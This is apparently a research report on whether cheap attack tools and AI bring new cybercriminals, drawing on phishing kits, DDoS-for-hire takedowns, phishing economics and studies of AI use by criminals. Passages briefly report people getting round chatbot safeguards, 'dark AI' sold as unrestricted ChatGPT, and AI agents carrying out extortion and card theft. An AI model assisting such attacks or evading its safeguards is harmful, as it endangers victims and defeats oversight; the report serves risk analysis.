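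A count of victims can easily be mistaken for a count of attackers, as reports on another service, 16shop, show. INTERPOL's *Notorious phishing platform shut down, arrests in international police operation* (2023) reports that 16shop sold tools "to compromise more than 70,000 users in 43 countries", so those users were victims. The Record's *Interpol takes down phishing-as-a-service platform used by 70,000 people*, citing Group-IB, instead reports that 16shop sold its tools to more than 70,000 users, which would make them customers.

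INTERPOL's version is more plausible. INTERPOL coordinated the investigation, and Krebs on Security (2023) puts the number of customers in the thousands, though it considers 70,000 far too low for the number of victims. An analyst who took the number of attackers from The Record's headline would probably overstate it by a factor of about ten.

It is hard to tell how many of these customers were new to phishing. Krebs on Security describes 16shop as simple enough for complete novices, but that doesn't show how many of its buyers were novices. Phishing kits had been circulating for more than a decade when LabHost opened, so some of its customers may have switched from an older kit. As with exploit kits, buyers also had to turn stolen details into money, which favoured people who already committed fraud.

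### When the kit steals from its user

Some kits were free, but many of those had a catch. In *There is No Free Phish*, Cova, Kruegel and Vigna examined 503 working kits that they collected over two months in 2008. They downloaded 353 from sites that gave kits away and found the other 150 on live phishing sites, where phishers had left them behind.

The researchers ran each kit on an isolated server, filled in its form with invented details, and recorded every email address the kit sent them to. They then searched the kit's code for those addresses and treated any that didn't appear in plain text as hidden. By this test, 129 of the 353 free kits and 61 of the 150 live ones secretly sent a copy of the stolen data to someone other than the kit's user, probably its author.

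Some of the tricks were simple. One kit assembled the hidden address a few letters at a time in a variable called "messege", which a user could easily mistake for the real variable, "message". Other kits included comments to assure the user that a section of code needed no changes.

The share among live kits may be too high for phishing as a whole, because the researchers could only collect kits that careless phishers had left on the server. They found none on the specially registered domains they associate with experienced phishers. But the practice was not limited to 2008, as Duo's *Phish in a Barrel* later identified more than 200 kits with hidden features. These features gave the kit's seller access to the web server, but not necessarily a copy of the stolen data.

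Rigged kits make it unclear who counts as the attacker. Suppose 1,000 beginners each trick ten people with a kit that secretly sends the stolen details to its author. The beginners lose interest before using any of the details, and the author empties all 10,000 accounts. An analyst who traces the stolen money will find one attacker, who was already a criminal. But the author reached those victims only because the beginners put the phishing pages online and sent the messages.

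It makes more sense to count both the beginners and the author. The beginners are newly enabled attackers, even though they earned nothing, and the author is an existing attacker who now reaches far more people. But the analyst should count the victims only once. In the earlier two-group calculation, entering the same 10,000 losses under both existing attackers and newcomers would double the estimated harm.

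Sellers who hosted phishing services had less need to secretly copy the passwords their customers stole. Krebs on Security reports that 16shop provided the domains that received the stolen passwords, so its operators could presumably have read everything their customers collected.

### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with so much traffic that ordinary users can't get through. Websites known as booters or stressers sell such attacks, often under the pretence of letting customers test their own servers. According to ASIS International, customers of one group of booters that police closed in 2025 only had to enter the target's internet address, choose the type and length of attack, and pay as little as €10.

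Many booters use a technique called reflection. They send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the return address, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks typically last five to ten minutes and often can't shut down a major site, but can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server. Customers have used these attacks to knock opponents out of online games and to disrupt school exams.

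Webstresser was probably the largest booter when police seized it in April 2018. According to Verdict, it had 151,000 registered users and was behind more than four million attacks, which is about 26 per account. A database from an earlier booter, vDOS, leaked in 2016 and listed tens of thousands of users.

The largest count of accounts comes from April 2026, when police in 21 countries took down 53 DDoS-for-hire domains. CyberScoop's *Officials seize 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in ongoing crackdown* reports that the seized databases held more than three million accounts. Police sent just over 75,000 warnings, about one for every 40 accounts.

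| Service | Users or accounts | Known to have paid | Attacks or victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabHost (phishing) | 10,000 users, by Europol's count | 2,000 | 480,000 card numbers |
| 16shop (phishing) | No reliable count | "Thousands" | More than 70,000 victims |
| vDOS (attacks for hire) | Tens of thousands | No count | More than 150,000 attacks |
| Webstresser (attacks for hire) | 151,000 registered | No count | More than 4 million attacks |
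| Booters in the 2026 seizures | More than 3 million accounts | No count | No count |

Three million accounts might represent far fewer attackers, because some people register out of curiosity and never buy anything, and others have accounts with several booters. Vu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited sites seized in 2022 and 2023 visited more than one. Booters that reopened after a seizure also made their customers register again, so police action may have inflated the number of accounts.

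Police have sometimes treated people who bought attacks differently from those who only registered. After the user database of a booter called LizardStresser leaked, British police arrested six people who had bought attacks. They visited about 50 others who had registered, which is not an offence in the UK, and told them to stay away from such attacks.

Even so, the number of attackers must be large. If only one account in 100 belonged to a separate person who had launched an attack, the 2026 databases would contain 30,000 attackers. Vu and colleagues checked the market weekly for two years and recorded 207 booters. An analyst who counted only people able to run a booter would have missed nearly everyone who used one.

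### How young and how skilled were the buyers?

According to Vu and colleagues, police believe that most booter users are minors, and tend to warn rather than prosecute them. The court cases also involve young people. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, lists a 17-year-old who pleaded guilty after the LizardStresser investigation and several operators aged 19 or 20. Many operators had been customers before they began selling attacks.

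Customers' ages in court cases are weak evidence about customers in general, since a careful adult is harder to catch than a careless teenager. The evidence on skill is better. Vu and colleagues logged visits to the sites that police had seized and found that only about 2% of sessions came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address. None came through Tor, a network that criminals often use to stay anonymous. At least one customer's software kept sending attack orders to a seized site for months.

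Most of these people probably could not have built an attack service themselves, so buying one gave them a new ability to carry out this kind of attack. This conclusion is firmer than for exploit kits or ransomware, where many of the customers investigators identified were already experienced criminals.

### What happened when police closed the services

If customers depend on booters, closing booters should stop many customers from attacking. Collier and colleagues tested this with data from honeypots, computers that pose as the badly configured servers used in reflection attacks. When a booter tries to use a honeypot, the researchers can record the victim and the time of the attack.

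They modelled the number of attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form, the model is

*ln(expected attacks in week t) = constant + 0.010t + seasonal effects + d × I*

where I is 1 during the weeks affected by an event and 0 otherwise. The 0.010 means that attacks were growing by about 1% a week, or roughly two-thirds a year. The effect of an event, as a proportion, is e^d − 1. For the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains just before Christmas 2018, d was −0.393, which means that attacks were 32% below the level the model would otherwise have predicted.

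| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man over vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences a creator of the Mirai attack network, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

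Collier and colleagues first looked for periods with unusually few attacks and then matched them to events in the news. This method makes chance matches more likely, and they note that other events may have contributed to the drop in October 2018. Differences between countries make a causal effect more believable. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell clearly in the US, Germany and Poland but not in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks rose by 146%, apparently in retaliation, so plenty of people could evidently still find a way to attack.

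HackForums was a popular hacking forum where booters advertised and customers compared them. When it closed its booter section and banned the adverts, nobody seized the booters, so they could carry on. Attacks still fell for longer than after any police seizure in the study, apparently because many customers relied on an easy way to find a service.

Paying had to be easy as well. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS in which only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin when PayPal was no longer an option. The others may have gone to a different booter, but some probably gave up. A small inconvenience can therefore deter a would-be attacker who has the money and a willing supplier.

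Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation that began on 14 December 2022, when police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. In a second wave in May 2023, police seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned.

The researchers measured the effect using two honeypot networks, alerts from the security company Netscout, and the running totals that many booters display on their websites. The table shows the approximate number of attacks per week before and after the first wave.

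| Source | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters often use | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% |

The sources give very different numbers of attacks, partly because each detects different kinds and booters have a reason to exaggerate. But all four recorded a statistically significant fall, which Vu and colleagues summarise as 20 to 40% of global attacks. The size of the fall is uncertain. In the Hopscotch data, its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 62% after adjustment for trend and season.

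Some of the fall may also have been unrelated to the police operation. Two of the four sources recorded a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable operation. Attacks recovered within about six weeks, and the second wave had no significant effect.

### Did the attackers leave or move?

Visits to the booters that reopened stayed 80 to 90% below their previous level, even after the number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have taken their customers, or that users found other services or methods. This would resemble what many LockBit affiliates seem to have done after police disrupted that service.

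The recovery could also have come from fewer people attacking more often. Honeypots record attacks rather than attackers, so if half the customers quit and the rest doubled their attacks, the total would be unchanged. Some customers are resellers, so a few accounts can have a large effect on that total. When one seized site received a surge of around 500 automated requests a day, Vu and colleagues traced it mainly to a single customer, probably a reseller.

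Neither operation removed the supply entirely. The two largest remaining booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. Customers who lost one service could move to another if they could find it. The takedowns therefore can't show how many people would attack if no booters existed, though presumably far fewer would. They do show that people stay interested through a gap of several weeks, and that a returning or new supplier will find customers.

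### Warning people before they buy

The UK tried to reduce the number of people who wanted to attack. Many users of booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, wrongly believed that these services were legal. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

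Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the US, indexing both to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the UK trend had a slope of 3.2 and the US trend had a slope of 5.3. During the advertising campaign, the UK slope fell to −0.1 while the US slope rose to 6.8. Attacks on France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia also kept rising until the Webstresser seizure in April 2018. UK attacks started growing again a few months after the adverts stopped.

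The researchers infer that the adverts kept new users out, and that the earlier growth had come from new users rather than from existing ones attacking more often. If they are right, the number of attackers was rising quickly when the technology was already well established. An analyst who assumed the number would stay at its 2016 level would have badly underestimated it by 2018.

Only one country departed from the common trend, however, and honeypots record the locations of victims, not attackers. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) cites data from one booter showing that 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from within the country. If the UK was similar, adverts that stopped all growth in domestic attacks should have roughly halved the growth in attacks on the UK, rather than ended it. Either most attacks on the UK were domestic, or the adverts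 also discouraged existing users, or something else held the numbers down.

Later campaigns did not clearly repeat the success. Moneva and Leukfeldt studied seven that ran in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. Using about two million recorded attacks, they compared changes in these countries with changes in six similar countries that had no campaign. The results were mixed, and they concluded that the adverts were not clearly effective in the short term. One campaign was broader than the British original, warning against hacking as well, and Google cut it short in Norway, so the two studies did not test quite the same thing.

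The NCA went further in 2022 by setting up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. These sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months around the time of the December seizures. They were mostly inactive after about a week, probably because news of them spread.

### How many more might want to attack?

Search adverts give a rough picture of the would-be attackers who never appear in a booter's database. In January 2018, Google displayed the NCA's adverts about 12,700 times and people clicked on them 517 times. In 2020, after the agency had adjusted its search terms, a campaign of just over two weeks produced 5.32 million displays and more than 57,000 clicks.

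One person may see an advert many times, so these numbers aren't counts of people. The original search terms also included "is hacking wrong", which a worried parent or a student might type. The large increase is probably due more to the choice of search terms than to any growth in interest.

Surveys that ask young people whether they have ever hacked can reach people who don't search for booters, but it is hard to estimate the number of attackers from the answers. A teenager who guessed his sister's password and one who broke into a company could both answer yes. Someone who paid a booter might answer no because he thinks hacking takes skill. Some respondents will exaggerate or hide what they did. The answers also cover several years, while a risk estimate usually needs the number of attackers in one year.

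A more useful survey would ask whether respondents had paid for an attack in the past year, and whether they could have carried it out without the service. It could also ask the others why they hadn't paid for one. Someone who didn't know where to buy an attack might start attacking if a tool made it easier, but someone who thought it was wrong probably wouldn't.

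## Does a larger number of attackers cause proportionally more harm?

A larger number of attackers often doesn't cause proportionally more harm. Phishers who target the same bank customers compete with one another, so doubling their number might mostly halve what each one steals. For some kinds of mass theft, an analyst could therefore leave newcomers out of the threat model with little loss of accuracy. That doesn't work for attackers who destroy more than they take, or for easy targets that nobody has attacked yet.

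### A shared pool of victims

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, treat phishing like fishing in open waters. Phishers draw on a limited pool of money that they can trick people into giving up, and none of them can keep the others out. The pool refills over time, but each theft shrinks it, sometimes by more than the amount stolen, because victims guard the rest of their money more carefully. In symbols,

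*dX/dt = f(X) − m × H*

where X is the size of the pool, f(X) is how fast it refills, H is the amount phishers steal, and m is 1 or more to allow for the victims' extra caution. Theft can continue at a steady level only if it matches the refill, so H = f(X)/m. Total takings rise with the phishers' total effort at first, reach a peak and then fall. If phishers reached everyone every day, the pool would be empty and there would be nothing left to steal.

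People keep taking up phishing until the average phisher's income falls to the cost of phishing, which is mostly the pay they give up elsewhere. The average phisher then does no better than someone in another low-skilled job.

Suppose, for illustration, that N phishers together steal 2,000 × N × (1 − N/200,000) dollars a year. The table shows how many people phish at four levels of cost.

| Yearly cost per phisher | Phishers | Average takings | Total takings |
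|---|---|---|---|
| $1,600 | 40,000 | $1,600 | $64 million |
| $1,200 | 80,000 | $1,200 | $96 million |
| $800 | 120,000 | $800 | $96 million |
| $400 | 160,000 | $400 | $64 million |

If a new tool cuts the cost from $800 to $400, 40,000 newcomers join and total takings fall by a third. An analyst who ignored the newcomers would overestimate the losses. But if the cost falls from $1,600 to $1,200, the number of phishers doubles and takings rise by half. So whether newcomers raise total takings depends on which side of the peak in takings a crime is on.

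Herley and Florêncio think that by 2008 phishing had already passed the point where more phishers stop increasing total takings. They argue that newcomers find it worthwhile to join as long as total takings are still rising, so the number of phishers can't settle before that peak. They also cite a survey in which 66% of people had received phishing emails, which left few new people to target. They allow for exceptions where something keeps newcomers out, or where costs at the peak would exceed takings. Crimes that are harder than phishing could easily meet one of these conditions. If so, a tool that made such a crime easier would increase total takings, at least at first.

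A tool can also enlarge the pool of money that phishers can steal. Herley and Florêncio exclude the money of people too savvy to fall for phishing. If AI writes more convincing messages, some of those people become possible victims, and phishers can steal more at every level of effort. The claim that easier phishing lowers total takings is about phishing becoming cheaper, but AI might make it both cheaper and more convincing.

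They estimated that attackers took only $61 million a year, from about 305,000 Americans who had an account compromised and lost $200 each. That is about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that researchers had counted in an underground market. The $200 is the median loss in a survey whose mean was $886. They distrusted the mean because a few exaggerated claims could have inflated it. But total losses depend on the mean, so $61 million is probably too low if some victims really did lose a lot. With the mean, the total would be $270 million, or about $2,400 per participant, which is still a poor annual income.

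People may keep joining anyway because they hear stories of easy money. Herley and Florêncio suggest that experienced phishers who have found the work unprofitable sell tools and services to newcomers who don't know this yet. The phishing kits described earlier, which secretly copied stolen data to someone else, are consistent with this explanation.

Competition also takes time to drive income down. News of gold in the Klondike reached Seattle in July 1897, more than 100,000 people set out in the next six months, and the gold was largely gone two years later. English privateers, who robbed Spanish and French ships from 1625, kept their unusually high profits for up to four years. A risk estimate that looks only 12 months ahead, like the one by Murray and colleagues, could end before competition has much effect on attackers' income.

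### Why most people are never attacked

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Herley and Florêncio, 2011) examines why most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, though many have weak security. Someone determined to rob one person needs to find only that person's weakest point. But an attacker who targets everybody has to make a profit across all of them, so users' combined effort on defence matters more than any one user's weak point.

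One of their examples is a bank account that a thief could open by knowing the name of the owner's dog. Suppose finding each dog's name costs $1, the name opens one account in 10,000, and the thief gets $2,000 from each account opened. Trying a million people costs $1 million and brings in $200,000. The attack loses money even though 100 people were vulnerable, and a thousand more thieves trying it would lose more. If AI cut the cost of finding each name to five cents, the same attack would make a profit of $150,000.

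Existing attackers could use new capabilities as easily as newcomers could, and they might leave few victims for newcomers, since one thief with good software can try a million people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Extra attackers add little harm if a scalable attack already reaches nearly everyone. In targeted attacks, each attacker can attack only a few people, so the number of attackers limits the number of victims. AI could make some targeted attacks scalable by doing the work on each victim, and newcomers would then add less to the total harm.

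Other limits come from the difficulty of starting and growing a criminal business. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) analyse cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship. They ask what infrastructure a crime needs to get started, what keeps people out, what holds back its growth and where that growth stops. In a summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they point out that criminals have the problems of a technology start-up without its access to finance. A malware gang can't raise venture capital, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits.

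A bottleneck can keep new attackers from adding much harm. Suppose a country's money launderers can handle the proceeds of 500 bank thefts a month, and thieves already commit that many. If new thieves double the number of break-ins, the launderers can charge more, but they can't move twice as much money until there are more launderers. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of online criminal markets, examines which parts of cybercrime people can and can't buy, and the parts they can't buy are the likely bottlenecks.

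### Harm without profit

The shared-pool argument concerns what criminals earn, but victims can lose much more. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues) separates indirect costs and the cost of defence from direct losses. When the number of phishers in the first table grows from 120,000 to 160,000, their takings fall by $32 million. But if each phisher also causes more than $800 a year in other costs, such as replacing cards and filtering email, total harm rises. At $2,000 each, it rises from $336 million to $384 million.

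Herley and Florêncio concede much of this. They write that if stolen money were the only problem, we might encourage as many people as possible to phish. They reject the idea because they think lost trust in email and online commerce matters more than the stolen money.

In extortion, the gap between the victim's loss and the attacker's gain can be larger still. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, an attack by an AI agent. The agent may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it did not encrypt the victim's data recoverably. The attacker may therefore have had no way to collect the ransom, and the victim had nothing to gain by paying.

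Attackers who don't want money have no reason to leave when profits fall. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, limits his argument to financially motivated crime against ordinary internet users. A teenager who pays €10 to knock an opponent out of a game isn't seeking a profit, and political attackers may accept large sacrifices for a cause. Herley and Florêncio list emotional ties among the reasons people stay in an unprofitable trade. They dismiss this reason for phishers, but it may be a political attacker's entire motive. Vandals still get in each other's way to some extent, because they can't take down a website that is already offline.

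### Did Uber's attackers leave easy targets untouched?

Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, argues that there are more easy targets than criminals can attack. His example is the 2016 break-in at Uber. In his account, two men hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. More than 100,000 of the logins worked. The men ranked the organisations they could reach by website popularity, started with Uber, and used only one other set of logins before they were arrested. Sanabria concludes that 99.997% of the working logins went unused, although using two out of 100,000 would leave 99.998%.

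Official accounts confirm the break-ins but not the number of working passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy* reports that the men downloaded 57 million Uber records and received $100,000 for promising to delete them. They then attempted extortion involving 90,000 user accounts at LinkedIn's Lynda.com. The department mentions "several victim corporations" but gives no figure for working passwords, nor does Courthouse News, which reported one hacker's testimony at a later trial.

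The count of "one other" may also be too low. *Hacker Who Testified Against Uber Exec Cops To Slack Heist* (Atkins, 2022) reports that a hacker who testified at that trial pleaded guilty to using stolen logins for Slack, a workplace chat service, to steal more than $4 million in cryptocurrency. Those logins may or may not have come from the original theft.

Even if the men did have 100,000 working logins, many of the accounts probably contained nothing worth stealing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they also had help from a "technically proficient hacker", who found the files after they handed over Uber logins. They may have stopped out of caution. They broke off contact with LinkedIn in January 2017, the month Uber tracked them down, and didn't plead guilty until October 2019. The case shows that a small group can find more openings than it uses, but it doesn't show how many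 profitable targets were left.

Where many such targets exist, harm should grow almost in proportion to the number of attackers. Suppose 10 million companies are worth attacking, and 1,000 groups can each attack 20 of them a year. Together, the groups reach 0.2% of the companies. Another 1,000 groups of equal ability would nearly double the number of victims, because the two sets of groups would rarely choose the same company.

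Newcomers don't need much skill to take advantage of this. Sanabria describes criminals who gave an AI tool called Cairn instructions as crude as "fetch credit cards". About 90% of the attacks failed, but they cost about $50 per success. By the reasoning of *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, such attacks are profitable if the average success brings in more than that.

Descriptions of past crimes can make analysts underestimate newcomers. After the guilty pleas in the Uber case, an FBI official spoke of "the most sophisticated cyber actors in the world". But according to testimony reported by Courthouse News, the hackers had copied a method they read about in online forums and were surprised that one of the stolen keys worked. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) finds that people describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, including very ordinary ones, because they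 have incentives to do so. An analyst who believes such descriptions may assume that stealing 57 million records requires a rare expert.

### How to count unequal attackers

Two ratios are enough to restate the earlier calculation with separate terms for existing attackers and newcomers. Let k be the number of newcomers for each existing attacker, and v the harm an average newcomer does as a share of what an average existing attacker does. If existing attackers do harm H a year, and newcomers don't take victims from them, then

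*total harm = H × (1 + kv)*

Suppose existing attackers continue to cause total harm H, k newcomers join for each existing attacker, and the average newcomer causes v times as much harm as the average existing attacker. Total harm is then H × (1 + kv). Multiplying the new headcount by the old average gives H × (1 + k), which is too high whenever v is below 1. Ignoring the newcomers gives H, which misses a share kv/(1 + kv) of the total.

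Suppose 1,000 existing attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $100,000 of harm per success. That is $100,000 of harm per attacker and $100 million in total each year. If 5,000 newcomers arrive, applying the old average to everyone gives $600 million a year, regardless of how often the newcomers attack, how often they succeed or how much harm each success does.

| Newcomers, compared with existing attackers | v | True total | Old average gives | Share missed by ignoring newcomers |
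|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the attempts, half the success rate, half the harm per success | 5% | $125 million | 4.8 times too much | 20% |
| As many attempts, half the success rate, half the harm per success | 25% | $225 million | 2.7 times too much | 56% |
| As many attempts, the same success rate, half the harm per success | 50% | $350 million | 1.7 times too much | 71% |

Ignoring newcomers is the smaller of the two errors in the first row and the larger in the third. Measured as a ratio, it is the smaller error when kv is less than √(1 + k) − 1. With five newcomers per existing attacker, each newcomer must do less than about 29% of the harm an existing attacker does. With 100, the cut-off falls to about 9%. AI agents could quickly move a crime down the table, since a beginner with an agent can make as many attempts as a professional.

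If newcomers compete for the same victims and cut existing attackers' harm by a share c, total harm becomes H × (1 − c + kv). In the first row, kv is 0.25, so if c were 20%, the 5,000 newcomers would increase total harm by only 5%. If c were larger than kv, total harm would fall, as total takings do past the peak in the phishing model.

### Why the factors aren't independent

An analyst who avoids both mistakes by using the correct average of each factor for the whole population can still underestimate the total harm. In the first row, the 6,000 attackers average 3.33 attempts each, a 5.83% success rate, and $58,333 of harm per success. Multiplying these three averages together and by 6,000 gives $68 million. The true total is $125 million, and the existing attackers alone do $100 million of harm.

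Averaging each factor separately gives the wrong answer because the people who attack most often also succeed most often and do the most harm when they succeed. The analyst can fix this by averaging success over attempts and harm over successes, or by calculating the harm from each group separately. Both methods give $125 million.

The number of attackers and the harm each one does can also change together, and an analyst who treats them as independent may then get the wrong total. Suppose that next year there are equally likely to be 1,000 or 5,000 attackers, and that the harm per attacker is equally likely to be $50,000 or $150,000. If the two are independent, expected harm is $300 million. If the larger number of attackers always coincides with the larger harm per attacker, because more people take up a crime when it is most damaging, expected harm is $400 million. If it always coincides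 with the smaller harm per attacker, because crowding reduces what each one does, expected harm is $200 million.

Defenders' responses also affect how harm grows with the number of attackers. A bank that loses more to fraud will spend more on stopping it, and one good filter can block 10,000 fraudsters for almost the same cost as 100. Newcomers who all use the same tool may also draw attention to it, leading companies to fix the underlying flaw and preventing experienced attackers from exploiting it too. In both cases harm grows more slowly than the number of attackers, though the extra spending on defence is also a cost of the attacks.

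Newcomers can also overload defenders. If police can investigate 200 attackers a year, each of 2,000 attackers has a 10% chance of being investigated. With 10,000 attackers, that chance falls to 2%, which might encourage others to join. Security staff who are handling hundreds of clumsy attacks may miss a skilled one. These effects could be strongest soon after a tool appears, before defenders have had time to hire people or replace old systems.

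### When one newcomer can cause a disaster

Averages are least useful when a few cases account for most of the harm. In a US government survey of identity theft that Herley and Florêncio cite, one respondent reported losing $485,000. Including that answer would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. The surveyors left it out because the record didn't seem consistent with so large a loss. Leaving out a doubtful claim is reasonable, but an analyst who routinely removes extreme cases will miss the disasters that matter most.

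Suppose each of the 5,000 newcomers in the first row also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, perhaps by releasing malware that spreads far beyond its target. That adds $500 million a year to expected harm. Competition among attackers does little to reduce this, because accidental disasters don't draw on a shared pool of money. Doubling the number of newcomers would raise the chance of at least one disaster in a year from 4.9% to 9.5%.

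There would still be about a 61% chance of ten years without one. After ten such years, the recorded harm would be $5,000 per newcomer per year, while the expected harm was $105,000. The crude estimate of $600 million, which treated every newcomer as an experienced attacker, would be slightly too low.

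## Has AI brought in new attackers so far?

AI has brought in at least a few new attackers, but nobody has shown that it has brought in many. The most detailed study found that AI was of little use to beginners on cybercrime forums up to December 2025. AI-assisted attacks have increased since September 2026, after better tools became available. The agencies reporting the increase haven't said how many attackers are behind it or whether any of them are new.

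### What people said on cybercrime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied how forum users talked about AI, using CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts. A search for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" found 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 began in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The last dated from 10 December 2025.

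Most of these threads had little to do with AI-assisted crime, partly because the search terms included common words such as "model". The researchers therefore read three smaller samples closely:

- 300 random threads, spread across forums and dates
- 300 threads spread across the topics that a statistical model had found
- 2,603 threads that a language model had linked to "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from plain-language requests

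Two researchers analysed these threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The researchers found little sign that AI had helped beginners carry out attacks. Forum users were excited about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards, but they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future. The researchers saw no significant evidence of beginners learning to hack from these products or building working tools with them. The apparent makers of one product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get similar results with a well-known trick.

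People who could already program got more out of AI. They reported saving time on routine code, often for a day job or a hobby, but warned that users had to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. Experienced members often mocked people who posted AI-written attack tools. AI had its clearest effect on spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which were already heavily automated.

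Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill had stopped being much of an obstacle before chatbots arrived. Beginners could already buy working scripts and services, or wait until the seller gave an old version away. Most had therefore never had to write malware, so a chatbot that made it easier to write didn't remove an obstacle for them. In the threshold model, AI hadn't lowered the required skill r, because the easiest route was still a ready-made script. The remaining hard work was mostly organisational, such as dealing with customers, cashing out and avoiding detection.

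Many newcomers also valued the friendships and sense of belonging that came with learning to hack as much as the knowledge itself, and forum members complained when others posted chatbot answers. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could replace forums for the people who use them. It is weaker evidence about people who would rather learn alone, since they might never have joined a forum.

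Safeguards seem to have helped as well. From late 2024, users found it hard to get around the restrictions on mainstream chatbots, and the methods they found usually stopped working within about a week. Some turned to models they could run on their own computers, which were slower and much less capable. The AI Security Institute's tests showed that such models have since improved a great deal.

### How far the forum evidence reaches

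The archive covers only forums that anyone can join, so the study misses invitation-only groups and people who talk only in private. Someone who has found a profitable use for AI also has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a method that worked would have led to a trade in tools and tutorials, as earlier methods did, and they found almost no such trade.

That reply is convincing for malware but less so for AI agents. When forum users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use mainstream companies' agents. If an ordinary subscription is enough, criminal suppliers have little to sell. So a lack of criminal products could mean either that AI isn't useful or that the legal product is good enough.

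The study also has no count of beginners who succeeded. The researchers looked for threads in which someone said AI had helped them overcome a barrier, and the language model picked out 106. When they read the threads, they found that nearly all of its specific labels were wrong, so they dropped the categories. Their conclusion rests on careful reading of a large sample, which should reveal a big change but could miss a few hundred successful newcomers.

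The timing of the data matters more than any of this. The data predate Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the challenges from RAND's trial; GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that matched Opus 4.6; and ARTEX, a free AI attack tool released in July 2026. Hughes and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period up to the end of 2025 and allow that a major innovation could change things in 2026. *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's summary of the study, advises industry "don't panic yet". The study is strong evidence about chatbots and early coding assistants, but weak evidence about agents that can carry out most of an attack themselves.

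AI could add attackers without teaching anyone to hack, in two ways that an uplift study would not detect. Forum users grew more worried in 2025 about losing programming jobs to AI, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers into cybercrime. They think this may turn out to be AI's most important effect on cybercrime. The university's summary also warns that companies are adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill.

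### The accounts Anthropic banned

Anthropic's data from much of the same period look more worrying. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100.

The score adds three components: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition because multiplying would give a score of zero whenever one component was missing, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would appear harmless. Addition is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate. But the score isn't an estimate of expected harm, and an analyst can't use it as a factor in N × a × p × h.

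The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 69% used the model to help develop attack tools. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, and their scores were unusually high. In the second half of the year, Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or moderate skill using the model during live operations.

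This last observation is the closest the study comes to evidence of new attackers. It suggests that less-skilled people were attempting things they would previously have left to others. However, Guru and colleagues don't say how many people did this, describe any of them individually, or report whether they had attacked anyone before.

Guru and colleagues write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but the figures they give are shares, which can fall even as the number of attackers rises. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a model and 330 of them score medium or higher. If 1,000 beginners join and all get low scores, the share drops from 33% to 16.5%. The rise that Anthropic measured could have come from existing attackers using the model for more dangerous work, from dangerous newcomers, or from low-risk users moving to other companies' models. They acknowledge that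 better detection may also have contributed.

The dataset is also limited to accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail for the researchers to classify. It could not include anyone who ran an open-weight model at home or kept their requests vague enough to avoid a ban. One person may have had several accounts.

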